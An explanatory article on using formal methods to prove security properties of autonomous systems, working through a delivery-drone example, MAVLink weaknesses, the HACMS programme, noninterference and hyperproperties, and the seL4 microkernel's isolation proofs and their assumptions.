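# Verifying and evaluating the security of autonomous systems with formal methods

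## What a security proof says about an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a software agent that operates a computer. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model or program satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows, whereas testing checks only some of them. Engineers have long applied it to processors, railway signalling and aircraft software, and researchers now apply it to robots. A security property is one that must hold whatever an attacker does, within stated limits on what the attacker can see, change and control. Such properties are important in autonomous systems because the system can act on a corrupted input without a person checking the action first.

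### One action, from camera to motors

A delivery drone with a camera, a mission computer, a flight computer and a radio link to its operator is descending into a customer's garden when a child walks onto the landing spot. The camera sends an image to the mission computer, where perception software turns it into a short description of the scene, in this case a person two metres from the landing point. Planning software uses the description to decide that the drone should climb back to ten metres and wait. The flight computer receives the new target height. Its control software compares the target with readings from motion sensors and satellite positioning, and sets a speed for each motor many times a second. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same division into perception, planning and control in driverless cars and unmanned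 aircraft.

An attacker can interfere at nearly every step. A printed pattern on the lawn may cause the perception software to miss the child. False satellite signals shift the flight computer's estimate of its position. A malformed image or packet may exploit a programming error on the mission computer, letting the attacker send the flight computer any targets they choose.

The most direct way into a drone is through its radio link. PX4, open-source flight-control software used in commercial drones, exchanges messages with the ground through a protocol called MAVLink, which does not encrypt or authenticate them by default. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, an attacker within range of an unsecured link can upload a new mission, disarm the motors, terminate the flight, or trigger an emergency landing with a fake battery report. The US government's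 vulnerability database lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the missing authentication (NIST, *CVE-2026-1579 Detail*, 2026).

### Faults and opponents

Safety here means preventing harm from faults or disturbances, such as a worn motor, a gust of wind or a software bug, while security means preventing harm from an intelligent opponent. Luckcuck (2021) points out in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a security failure can cause a safety failure. The vocabulary can be confusing, because specialists call any requirement that something bad never happens a "safety property", and that includes many security requirements.

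Random testing estimates how often a random input causes trouble, which matters for safety but not when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the drone's packet-reading code has a bug that only one value of a 32-bit field triggers. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it. The drone would rarely receive that value in ordinary flight either, so a safety engineer could reasonably accept the bug. But an attacker who reads the source code can find the value and send it every time.

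Testing works fairly well against ordinary bugs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, cite a robot whose field tests found 33 bugs, all but one of which could be reproduced in a crude simulation. But normal operation had already exposed those bugs. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a worse kind in a driverless car. The car's steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed, so on a tight turn the car strayed from its planned path towards a concrete barrier. The safety system then braked, which lowered the speed and tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component worked in isolation. In traffic the failure required an unlucky combination of circumstances, but someone who knew about it could try to create them, perhaps by obstructing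 the road with a parked van.

### The main techniques

A model checker takes a finite model of the system, usually a set of states with the permitted moves between them, and a property, usually written in temporal logic, a notation for what always or eventually happens. It examines every state the system can reach, then either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. Once the model exists, the process is automatic. The trouble is size, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so forty of them allow about a trillion. Luckcuck and colleagues mention a home-assistant robot for which checking each property took around ten gigabytes of memory.

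Theorem proving relies more on people. A specialist writes the system and the property as mathematics and builds a proof with software that checks each step. The output is the proof itself, which can cover infinitely many states, so the technique suits continuous motion. In one case Luckcuck describes, researchers proved that a ground robot keeps its distance from both stationary and moving obstacles, and the software completed 85% of the steps on its own. The remaining steps limit how well the technique scales because they take a specialist's time. When an attempt fails, the specialist may not know whether the property is false or the proof needs another idea.

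A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula about numbers, bit strings or arrays and searches for values that make it true. To prove a property, the engineer gives the solver the property's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the property holds, and any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample. Suppose the flight computer accepts a climb command whenever the current height plus the climb, computed in 16 bits, is at most 120 metres. The solver could return a height of 100 and a climb of 65,500, because that sum wraps round to 64 and passes the check. Sometimes the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time, typically when formulas multiply variables together or quantify over unbounded sets. Many program verifiers use SMT solvers, though programmers usually have to add extra annotations for loops. One such verifier is Dafny, which uses a solver called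 Z3. Researchers used Dafny to verify three safety properties of a grasping algorithm for a debris-collecting satellite.

Abstract interpretation analyzes program code by tracking ranges instead of exact values. If an index always lies between 0 and 255 and the array has 256 entries, then no input can make the program write outside the array. The analysis returns a list of places where an error might occur, and an empty list proves that none of the errors it looks for can happen. It can handle very large programs, but it loses precision. A variable that is always either −1 or 1 gets the range from −1 to 1, which contains 0, so the tool warns of a division by zero that can never occur. On a large program, there can be too many false alarms for engineers to review, even when the computer can finish the analysis.

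Reachability analysis applies a similar idea to physical motion. It takes the equations of motion, a set of starting conditions and bounds on disturbances such as wind, and computes a region containing every position the system could reach within a given time. If a drone starts at rest and the wind accelerates it by at most half a metre per second squared, it drifts at most one metre in two seconds, even with no correction. If the region does not overlap the building, the drone will not hit it within that time. An overlap does not prove that a collision is possible, because the computed region is usually larger than the true one. The overestimate grows with the time horizon, and each additional continuous variable increases the computation required.

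A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can prove every true one. For programs in general, no automatic method that always finishes can be both, so tool builders have to choose. An abstract interpreter is typically sound but gives false alarms. A bounded model checker examines only runs up to a fixed length. Its counterexamples are real in the model, but finding none does not rule out errors in longer runs. When a system faces an attacker, soundness is usually worth the false alarms, because an engineer can dismiss a false alarm in an afternoon, while an attacker may find a real error that the tool missed.

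### A four-state command handler

The command handler is the part of the flight computer's software that receives commands from the radio and acts on them. A tiny model of it has four states, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts: whether the current command carries a valid signature, and whether the handler is executing it. A signature here is a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the drone.

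| State | Meaning | Next state, original handler | Next state, repaired handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signed command received | B | B |
| B | Signed command executing | A or C | A or C |
| C | Unsigned command received | D | A or C |
| D | Unsigned command executing | A or C | A or C |

The model starts in A, with the operator's take-off command. After each execution, the next command may come from the operator or an attacker, which is why B leads to both A and C. The property is that the handler never executes an unsigned command, so D must be unreachable.

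The model checker explores the original handler and returns the run A, B, C, D. The take-off command arrives and executes, then an unsigned command arrives and executes too. Real software can behave this way. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that PX4 accepts all messages while no key is loaded, whatever the signing setting.

In the repaired handler, C no longer leads to D. The handler drops the unsigned command and waits for the next one. The checker starts from A and collects every state it can reach: B from A, then A or C from B, then A or C again from C. No move leads out of the set {A, B, C}, and D is not in it. These two facts prove that no run starting from A reaches D, however long the run is, even if it is too long to test.

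The proof also depends on several conditions that are not in the table. One is that the attacker does not have the key. PX4's documentation is inconsistent about how hard it is to plant a first key. According to the signing page, the software accepts new keys only over a USB cable, but according to the hardening guide for version 1.17, any device that can reach a link can set the first one. If the guide is right for a given drone, an attacker who sets the key before the owner does can sign commands that count as genuine in the model.

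The model also has no clock, so it treats a replay of an old signed command as valid. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes a partial protection, in which the receiver rejects packets whose timestamp is more than a minute behind its clock. PX4 always accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, including reports of nearby aircraft. These are not commands, so the property holds, but a drone that steers around traffic might still swerve to avoid a falsely reported aircraft.

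### Under these assumptions, for this model

Every formal verification result establishes that a property holds for a model under certain assumptions. The proof is conclusive about the model, but other evidence is needed to show that the model matches the machine and that the assumptions hold where the machine operates. *Safe-ROS* (2025), for example, describes a design in which a verified component monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot breaks a safety rule. The paper includes a proof that the component's logic meets its requirements, and acknowledges that the proof leaves out perception errors, message delays and actuator uncertainty.

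Omissions from a model of the world matter more when an attacker can exploit them. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose verifying that the decision-making program never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, where its beliefs are what it has stored about the world. They state that the guarantee covers the system's decisions, not their effects. This is a reasonable limit when the concern is accidents, since nobody can model the world perfectly. But an attacker who fools a drone's camera can bring it down on a child while every verified statement about its decisions remains true.

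Larger systems need a chain of such results. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) specifies what each component assumes and guarantees, and uses these specifications to guide the verification of each component by whatever technique suits it. In the drone, the flight computer might assume that the mission computer never requests a height above 120 metres. Someone then has to prove that the mission computer never does so, even when an attacker controls the camera software running on it. Otherwise the flight computer's proof depends on an assumption the attacker can break.

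Some of the proof's assumptions are about the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. For the command handler, this includes the processor, the signature-checking code, and the operating system that stops other programs from overwriting the key. It also includes the camera driver unless something isolates the driver from the handler. Providing that isolation is one reason to use a microkernel such as seL4, a very small operating system core that leaves most services to separate components. Robots tend to depend on a lot of trusted software. Many use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a layer that passes messages between programs, and Luckcuck and colleagues observe that people often simply assume such layers are sound. The developers of one monitoring tool for ROS could not verify the tool because they would have needed a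 model of ROS itself.

### What researchers have verified on robots

Two surveys give a rough picture of practice. Luckcuck and colleagues analysed 63 papers from 2007 to 2018. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) extended the period to 2024 in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, selecting 181 papers from 20,764 search results. Their counts include runtime monitoring, in which a component checks the running system for violations of a specification. A paper can appear in more than one row.

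| Approach | Luckcuck and colleagues, 63 papers | Azaiez and colleagues, 181 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |
| Runtime monitoring or verification | 3 | 24 |
| Combinations of formal methods | 8 | 31 |

Model checking dominates both columns. Azaiez and colleagues caution that some of that lead may come from their search, because their queries named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving. The queries did not name SMT solving, abstract interpretation or reachability analysis, so the missing rows are weak evidence that roboticists neglect those techniques. The two surveys also searched differently, so the years are only loosely comparable. Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a machine-learning component, with at most six in any year.

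Neither survey counts how many of these papers verified a property against an attacker. Luckcuck and colleagues included security among the properties in scope, but their tables sort papers by notation, tool and technique. The case studies suggest that the number is small. Most involve foraging swarms, football robots, rovers, cars avoiding collisions, and pilotless aircraft coping with brake failure or low fuel. The hazards in these examples come from physics, faults or other traffic.

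The same pattern appears in the more recent *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. One of its cases is a drone for inspecting mines that must find its own way home if it loses its signal. The case treats this loss as a failure, but a jammer could cause it deliberately and time it for the worst point in the flight. A safety analysis based on failure rates would not cover such an attack.

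This is partly because two groups of specialists work separately. Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues (2023) note that autonomous robots are both safety-critical and security-critical, yet formal verification and threat modelling, the analysis of what attackers might do, proceed independently. Maple, Bradbury and colleagues (2020), in *Security-Minded Verification of Space Systems*, had already proposed joining the two, so that verification engineers could formalise and check security properties based on the threats that analysts identify.

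## Stating the attacker and the properties to prove

To prove that the delivery drone is secure, engineers first have to define "secure" and specify the attacker it must be secure against. They usually start by listing the assets, which are the things an attacker might want to damage, steal or take over, and the entry points through which an attacker's data can get in. Then they choose the attacker model, derive requirements from known attacks, and write each requirement in a logic that a verification tool can check.

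The drone's assets include control of its motors, the signing key, the parcel, its video of people's gardens and the safety of anyone underneath. Its entry points include the radio, the camera, the satellite receiver, the USB port and any software from an outside supplier. In a reasonable attacker model, the attacker can read, send and jam radio messages and take complete control of a supplier's video-streaming software, but has neither the signing key nor physical access to the drone. Each extra power given to the attacker makes the proof stronger but harder to obtain. Forgetting an entry point is worse than openly choosing a weak attacker, because no later proof will cover it and nobody will know about the gap.

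### Combining threat analysis with verification

Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues, in *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages*, applied this procedure to driverless vehicles that broadcast their position, speed and heading to each other. They picked one use of the messages, avoiding collisions, and listed who might interfere, from a lone outsider to a nation-state. They also listed what an attacker might want, such as causing a crash, clearing traffic from a route, stealing a vehicle or posing as an emergency vehicle. They sorted the possible attacks using STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They then scored each attack for impact and likelihood, using expert judgement because there is too little data on attacks against new systems. Spoofing and denial of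 service scored highest, so the team concentrated on those.

For spoofing, they modelled a convoy of three vehicles in SPIN, a model checker. The tail vehicle copies the leader's speed, and the middle vehicle takes the average of the speeds that the other two report. The property is that no vehicle ever catches up with the one in front:

G ¬(middle ≤ 0) ∧ G ¬(tail ≤ middle)

Here G means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and each name stands for that vehicle's distance behind the leader. SPIN confirmed the property. The team then added an attacker who could replace a message with a false one, and SPIN found a sequence of events that ends in a crash. The attacker tells the middle vehicle that the leader is travelling at speed 1 when the leader is really travelling at speed 5. The middle vehicle slows down, and the tail, still matching the leader, runs into it. The vehicles and the property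 had not changed, so the original proof held only because the model had no attacker.

The team fixed this by adding a distance sensor. A following vehicle now stops if the gap ahead falls below 10 units and speeds up if it exceeds 25, regardless of the messages it receives. The same attacker could no longer cause a crash, but the modelled attacker cannot interfere with the sensor, and a real one might blind it. Farrell and colleagues also know of no systematic way to list every model that includes a spoofing attack.

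For denial of service, they used the program verifier Dafny to prove that the sending algorithm always waits 100 milliseconds to one second between messages. Then they deleted the assumption that sensor readings fall within sensible ranges, and the proof still succeeded. An attacker who feeds in false readings can therefore corrupt the contents of the messages but cannot stop them going out on time. Repeating a proof without one of its assumptions takes little effort and shows which assumptions an attacker would gain by breaking.

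The team could not prove that a vehicle processes every message it receives, so they used a runtime monitor that raises a warning instead. The on-board computer they considered needs 14 milliseconds to check one signature, so it can check about 71 messages a second, while fifty cars each sending ten messages a second produce 500. In a simulation with up to fifty cars and no attacker, 94.7% of the logged events broke the limit.

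Turning threats into logic still takes judgement, because STRIDE's categories have no formal definitions. Farrell and colleagues classify a vehicle's failure to send its messages often enough as denial of service, whereas the European standards body ETSI classifies it as repudiation.

### How the HACMS team chose its requirements

The best-known attempt to do this for drones was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Between 2012 and 2017, one of its teams rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Like the delivery drone, both aircraft have separate mission and flight computers. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the requirements rested on two assumptions.

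The team allowed an authorised user to command anything, including a crash, because they thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user of a military aircraft might need to do. This made the problem much simpler, since the software only had to establish that a command was well-formed and came from an authorised user. It also meant not defending against an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity.

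The other assumption was that nobody can prevent radio jamming. Anyone nearby can transmit noise, or flood the receiver with messages that it must spend time rejecting. No software could therefore guarantee that the drone always receives its operator's commands. The team instead required the drone always to reject unauthorised commands, to execute authorised ones promptly when nobody is attacking the link, and to follow a predetermined behaviour when the link fails.

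The team derived the specific requirements from two public catalogues. The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) describes methods that attackers use. From these the team drew general principles, such as authorisation, secure storage and availability, and turned them into requirements on the whole aircraft. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes mistakes in software and hardware. The team used it to work upwards from the code, eliminating types of mistake that many attacks depend on, such as arithmetic overflow and unsafe use of memory. The two approaches complement each other, because an engineer who thinks only about attackers' goals may never consider an overflow in a packet reader, and a list of coding mistakes doesn't cover what to do when radio contact is lost.

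The team wrote many of the requirements as assume-guarantee contracts for individual components. The Little Bird uses a NATO protocol that gives each ground station a numbered level of authority. According to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), one contract guarantees that the current authority level is at least 4 whenever a navigation command (a message numbered from 800 to 999) reaches the software that acts on it. An automatic tool proved this from the contracts of the individual components.

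A later DARPA project automated part of the search for requirements and dropped the unconditional trust in the ground station. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that analyze a model of the design and suggest requirements. Engineers can reject a suggestion, but they record the reason. For a surveillance drone, the analysis identified the ground station and the mission-planning software as the main sources of attack and led to seven new requirements. In the resulting design, the drone requests evidence that the ground station's software is intact and blocks the station's messages if the evidence is unsatisfactory.

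### Four properties for the delivery drone

The drone's attacker model and the HACMS requirements suggest four properties. They use linear temporal logic, in which F means "eventually" and an arrow means "implies", plus the quantifier ∀π, which means "for every run π".

| Property in words | Property in logic |
|---|---|
| Only authenticated commands execute | G(execute → authentic) |
| Keys do not leak | G ¬attackerKnows(key) |
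| Payload software cannot influence flight | ∀π ∀π′: G(inputs(π) = inputs(π′)) → G(motors(π) = motors(π′)) |
| Loss of the link triggers the fallback behaviour | G(linkLost → F fallback) |

The formula for authenticated commands is the property to prove for the four-state command handler. An engineer must define "authentic" as both validly signed and fresh to exclude the replays that the handler's model allowed.

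A requirement that the attacker never knows a key must count as known whatever the attacker can work out from intercepted messages. The standard network attacker model used to analyse protocols includes rules for what can be worked out. A stricter requirement, that changing the key makes no difference to anything the attacker sees, would rule out useful designs. For example, a drone that signs its status reports produces different signatures under different keys, even when nobody can recover the key from them.

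The payload software here is the supplier's video-streaming program. In the formula, "inputs" means everything the drone receives except from that program. So if two runs differ only in what the streaming program does, the motor commands must be identical. The perception software can't satisfy this property, because it is supposed to make the drone climb when a child appears. It needs a weaker property, for example that it can affect flight only by requesting a height between 10 and 120 metres.

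The fallback formula has the same form as an example in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025). It is too weak because it only requires the fallback to trigger "eventually", so a drone could satisfy it by hovering without a link until its battery is nearly flat and only then starting to return home. Adding a deadline fixes this, for example by requiring the fallback within three seconds of losing the link. The Little Bird's contracts included a 200-millisecond deadline for acting on certain requests for control.

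### Why noninterference compares two runs

The payload property is an example of noninterference, which requires that one component's actions not affect what another can observe. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982 as a secrecy rule, under which deleting every command from users with high clearance should not change what users with low clearance see. The payload property applies the same idea to protect the drone's flight software from a component that an attacker may control.

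Suppose a flight log shows that the streaming program sent a 1 and the drone then turned left. In one design, the drone always turns left at that point. In another, it turns left after a 1 and right after a 0. Both designs can produce this log, but only the first satisfies noninterference. Telling them apart requires knowing what the drone would have done in a different run, where the program sent a 0. By contrast, if the drone executes an unsigned command, the log of that single run is enough to prove the violation.

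Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. Ordinary temporal logics can refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, an extension that includes the phrase "for every run". An ordinary model checker can still check formulas like the drone's if the engineer combines the system with a copy of itself, so that one run of the pair contains two runs of the original (*Verifying Hyperliveness*, 2020). This makes the model much larger. If the system has a trillion possible states, the pair has a trillion trillion. The developers of the seL4 microkernel used a theorem prover instead to prove its noninterference.

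A property proved of a design may also fail to hold for the code. Engineers often prove a property of a design that leaves some choices open, then write code that makes those choices. If every run of the design obeys a one-run property, so does every run of the code. Clarkson and Schneider show that noninterference, however, can be lost in this step. A program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit reveals nothing through the set of outputs it could produce, but a programmer can legitimately narrow those options to "always output the secret bit", which leaks the secret. The drone's formula avoids this problem because it requires identical motor commands in every pair of runs, so a design that leaves the choice of commands open does not satisfy it.

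### A correct proof with a missing property

All four properties can hold while an attacker destroys the drone. ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot, accepts a command to release the parachute. According to its documentation, the drone should not be gaining height at the time, but researchers found that the software did not enforce this. An authentic, correctly signed command can therefore open the parachute during a climb, even when no key has leaked, the streaming program has done nothing and the link is working.

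Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point to a gap in the HACMS approach, which guaranteed that commands were authenticated and well-formed but not that they were harmless. They define a stealthy attack as one that uses commands the protocol allows. Their attacker has taken over the ground station, as a disgruntled employee might, and some of the drone's software, but not the flight-control software. The HACMS team had set this attacker aside by assuming that an authorised user may command anything.

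Another of the paper's examples is PX4's maximum pitch rate, the speed at which the drone may tip forwards or backwards. The operator can set it as high as 1,800 degrees per second, and the default is 220. Earlier researchers had found that a value of 221 caused a crash when two related settings were high. The remaining example concerns mission uploads, in which the ground station announces how many waypoints it will send. In one reported incident, a pilot re-sent some waypoints after an error, and during the next mission the drone began following instructions from the previous one. An attacker could plant old waypoints deliberately.

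The defence combines isolation with a monitor. The seL4 microkernel runs the networking software in one virtual machine and the flight software in another, with a small area of shared memory between them. A monitor called DATUM checks each command before it reaches the flight software. DATUM's rules cover the order of messages and the values in them. For example, the ground station must send exactly the number of waypoints it announced. Both parts are needed because isolation alone lets an authentic but harmful command through, and on an ordinary operating system an attacker who controls the networking software could send packets around the monitor.

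Amorim and colleagues sent the monitor the messages for all three attacks, and it detected each one. They measured the overhead on simulated drones flying a 25-waypoint mission.

| Configuration | ArduPilot delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 delay | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
| With isolation and monitor | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

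Almost all the added delay on PX4 comes from passing messages between the virtual machines, and the monitor itself adds about a quarter of a millisecond. These delays look tolerable for commands from the ground. The detection result is weaker evidence, because the team wrote rules for three known attacks and then tested against those same attacks. It doesn't show how many of MAVLink's 300-odd other commands can cause harm in combinations that no rule covers.

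For the delivery drone, the missing parachute property is easy to write:

G(openParachute → ¬climbing ∧ height > minimum)

Whether the rule should hold without exception is less clear. Amorim and colleagues mention that a skilled pilot might break a parachute rule on purpose, to lose speed before a head-on collision. The HACMS team's reason for trusting authorised users made sense for a military aircraft, but a delivery company has less need of such manoeuvres and more reason to worry about a stolen password, so it would probably do better with the restriction.

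### Testing the specification

No tool can detect that a property is missing from the list, but analysts can check whether the listed properties mean what their authors intended. The most common problem is vacuous truth. The formula G(execute → authentic) holds for a command handler that never executes anything, because a statement of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Similarly, the fallback property holds in any model where the link never fails. Analysts can rule out vacuous truth by asking the model checker for a run in which the "if" part is true. The repaired command handler has such a run, in which it executes the operator's signed take-off command.

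A rule can also be so strict that it blocks normal use, as the sample rule for the pitch-rate attack appears to be. It caps the maximum pitch rate at the product of three controller settings, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, so the cap is zero whatever the weights, and the rule would reject PX4's default of 220 degrees per second. With positive weights, the cap also rises as the settings rise, even though high settings made the drone crash. Running the rule on the factory settings would reveal that it is too strict, but testing the monitor only on attacks would not, because a monitor that rejected every command would pass.

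Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because they make everything provable. Suppose one engineer assumes that the mission computer never requests a height above 120 metres, and another assumes that every route begins with a climb to 130 metres. No run satisfies both, so a verifier can "prove" any property of the drone, including that it never crashes. An easy test is to have the verifier try to prove something absurd, such as 1 = 2, from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. Engineers can also use a tool to check whether any set of runs satisfies all the requirements together. Finkbeiner explains that this is decidable for HyperLTL formulas that use only "for every run", but that no algorithm can settle every case once a formula says "for every run there exists another run".

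Requirements can be consistent and still impossible to implement. "Carry out every operator command within 200 milliseconds" and "never climb above 120 metres" are consistent, because both can hold if the operator never commands a climb above 120 metres. But no software can guarantee both, since the operator might give that command. Engineers call a set of requirements realizable if some implementation could meet them all for every permitted input. The HACMS team's contract-checking tool could test for consistency and realizability.

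Counterexamples can expose a badly written property as well as a faulty system. The HACMS team expected to prove that the Little Bird enters its manual waypoint mode only while the ground station's authority is at level 4 or 5. The tool found a run in which the aircraft accepted the command at level 4, the ground station then gave up control, and the mode changed a moment later, when the level was 0. Rockwell Collins concluded that the formula was probably wrong, because it should have checked the level when the command arrived.

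Another counterexample arose because the model had no message queue. Each new message erased the previous one, so an uploaded route could disappear before the aircraft acted on it. The team acknowledged that the real software did not match this assumption, or the assumption that software tasks never interrupt each other. It argued that the results were still informative despite both, in the case of interruptions because each task's running time was tiny compared with the interval between runs. That argument is fair for timing in normal operation, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who deliberately fills the queue, because a model without a queue cannot represent that attack.

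Finally, engineers can break the model on purpose and see whether the proof fails. The HACMS team checked the claim that the quadcopter's motor controller receives only commands that have passed through decryption. The check correctly failed on a version of the design in which a safety controller could send messages that bypassed decryption, and it showed where the failure occurred. For the delivery drone, an engineer might give the attacker the signing key, remove the signature check, or connect the streaming program directly to the flight computer. At least one property should fail each time. If they all still hold, most likely the attacker in the model can't reach the part that the engineer broke, or the properties don't cover it.

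## Isolating components that may be compromised

The delivery drone's mission computer runs Linux, the camera driver, the perception software and the supplier's video-streaming program. Together they contain millions of lines of code, too much to verify in practice. On an ordinary operating system, an attacker who takes over one program can often take over the rest by exploiting a single bug in the operating system's core. The practical alternative is to assume that the attacker already controls most of the software and prove that the attacker still can't reach the few critical components.

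Most of that proof concerns the code that keeps programs apart. In the seL4 microkernel, this is about 10,000 lines of C (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*). That is small enough to verify, although the proofs about seL4 and its companion components exceed a million lines. Isolation also comes first because later proofs depend on it. For example, the proof about the command handler does not hold if the streaming program can overwrite the handler's memory.

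### How capabilities work

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Most kernels include drivers, file systems and networking, but seL4 does little more than run threads, keep programs' memory separate, deliver interrupts and pass messages.

Programs can use these services only through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to something the kernel manages, such as a thread, a block of memory or a message channel, with a set of rights over it. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, so a program can't forge one. Suppose the drone's mission manager holds a capability to send on the channel that leads to the flight computer, and the streaming program doesn't. The streaming program then can't even refer to that channel. An attacker who becomes administrator of the Linux system around the streaming program still can't use the channel,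 because Linux administrator rights are not seL4 capabilities.

Components can pass capabilities to each other over channels that permit it, so engineers need to check the permissions at start-up and also know that later transfers can't make them dangerous.

### What the theorems state

The theorems refer to an access-control policy, which lists the components and what each may do to the others. One entry might allow the perception software to send messages to a filter.

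| Theorem | Statement |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Every behaviour of the kernel's C code is one that its specification allows: behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification) |
| Authority confinement | In every state the system can reach, components have no authority beyond the policy: authority(state) ⊆ policy |
| Integrity | If a component's actions change some data, the policy allows that component to change them |
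| Intransitive noninterference | What a component observes depends only on information that reaches it along flows the policy allows |

Functional correctness rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and many other common mistakes in the kernel. It doesn't show that the specified behaviour is secure, so the other theorems are still necessary. Researchers proved those theorems about the specification, which is much easier than proving them about the code, and then used functional correctness to carry them over to the code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues caution in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that confidentiality needs extra care in this step, because the code can narrow the options that the specification allows. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program narrows them to "always output the secret bit".

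Authority confinement covers capabilities passed between components. If the policy gives the streaming program no write access to the signature checker, the program will never gain it. Integrity limits the damage a component can do with the authority it has. If the perception software can only send messages to a filter, the only things it can change outside itself are the filter's message buffer and whether the filter's thread is waiting.

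"Intransitive" means that permissions do not chain. The policy can let information flow from the perception software to the filter, and from the filter to the mission manager, without letting the perception software contact the mission manager directly. The filter is useful because all information from the perception software to the mission manager has to pass through it.

The theorems' guarantees depend on how engineers configure the system. Confidentiality holds only between seL4's domains, each of which runs in fixed time slots, and not between arbitrary threads (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Proofs*). The drone's signing key and the streaming program therefore belong in different domains. The theorems ensure that no component can take away another's memory, but guaranteeing processor time also requires a suitable schedule and a limit on how long the kernel itself takes.

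### What the proofs leave out

According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware.

Direct memory access (DMA) is a particular problem for a drone because it lets a device such as a camera write to memory without involving the processor. A misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel, and the proofs assume that none does. Many processors have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, and Klein and colleagues suggest using it when untrusted software controls a device. But no verified configuration accounts for that unit, so if an attacker controls the camera's driver, the drone's isolation depends partly on hardware settings that no seL4 theorem covers. The original noninterference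 theorem (NICTA, 2013) avoided the problem by requiring DMA to be off.

The confidentiality proof also excludes timing channels. When a program reads from memory, the processor keeps a copy in a fast cache, which affects how long later reads take. Another program sharing the cache can time its own reads and infer what the first one did. The Spectre attacks extract data this way, as Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026) points out. A compromised streaming program might recover part of the drone's signing key without breaking an access rule. Earlier tests, which Sison (2026) reviews, found that some x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing parts of their internal state, so software could not close some channels. Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 closes timing channels on hardware that allows it.

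Experience suggests that the problems lie in the proofs' assumptions. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since the proof's completion in 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes several serious defects of this kind that the July 2026 release fixed. On 32-bit Arm, a component with enough control over memory could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer in use. This affected even verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. Systems built with seL4's standard component frameworks were not exposed, because those frameworks don't hand out the necessary capabilities. On x86-64, in a configuration without proofs, a malicious virtual machine and its supporting software could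 together run their own code inside the kernel.

The next release fixed more problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs' scope. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Anthropic had reported some of them. These problems don't contradict the theorems, but they do mean that a drone company should spend its testing budget on the small amount of unverified code.

### Which processors the proofs cover

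Each proof applies to a particular processor architecture and configuration. Hypervisor mode matters most for the drone, because seL4 uses it to run a Linux system inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements and is current as of December 2026. The last column shows whether a further proof connects the C code to the machine code that runs. Such a proof removes the need to trust the compiler.

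| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes | No | No | No |
| x86-64 | Yes | No | No | No |

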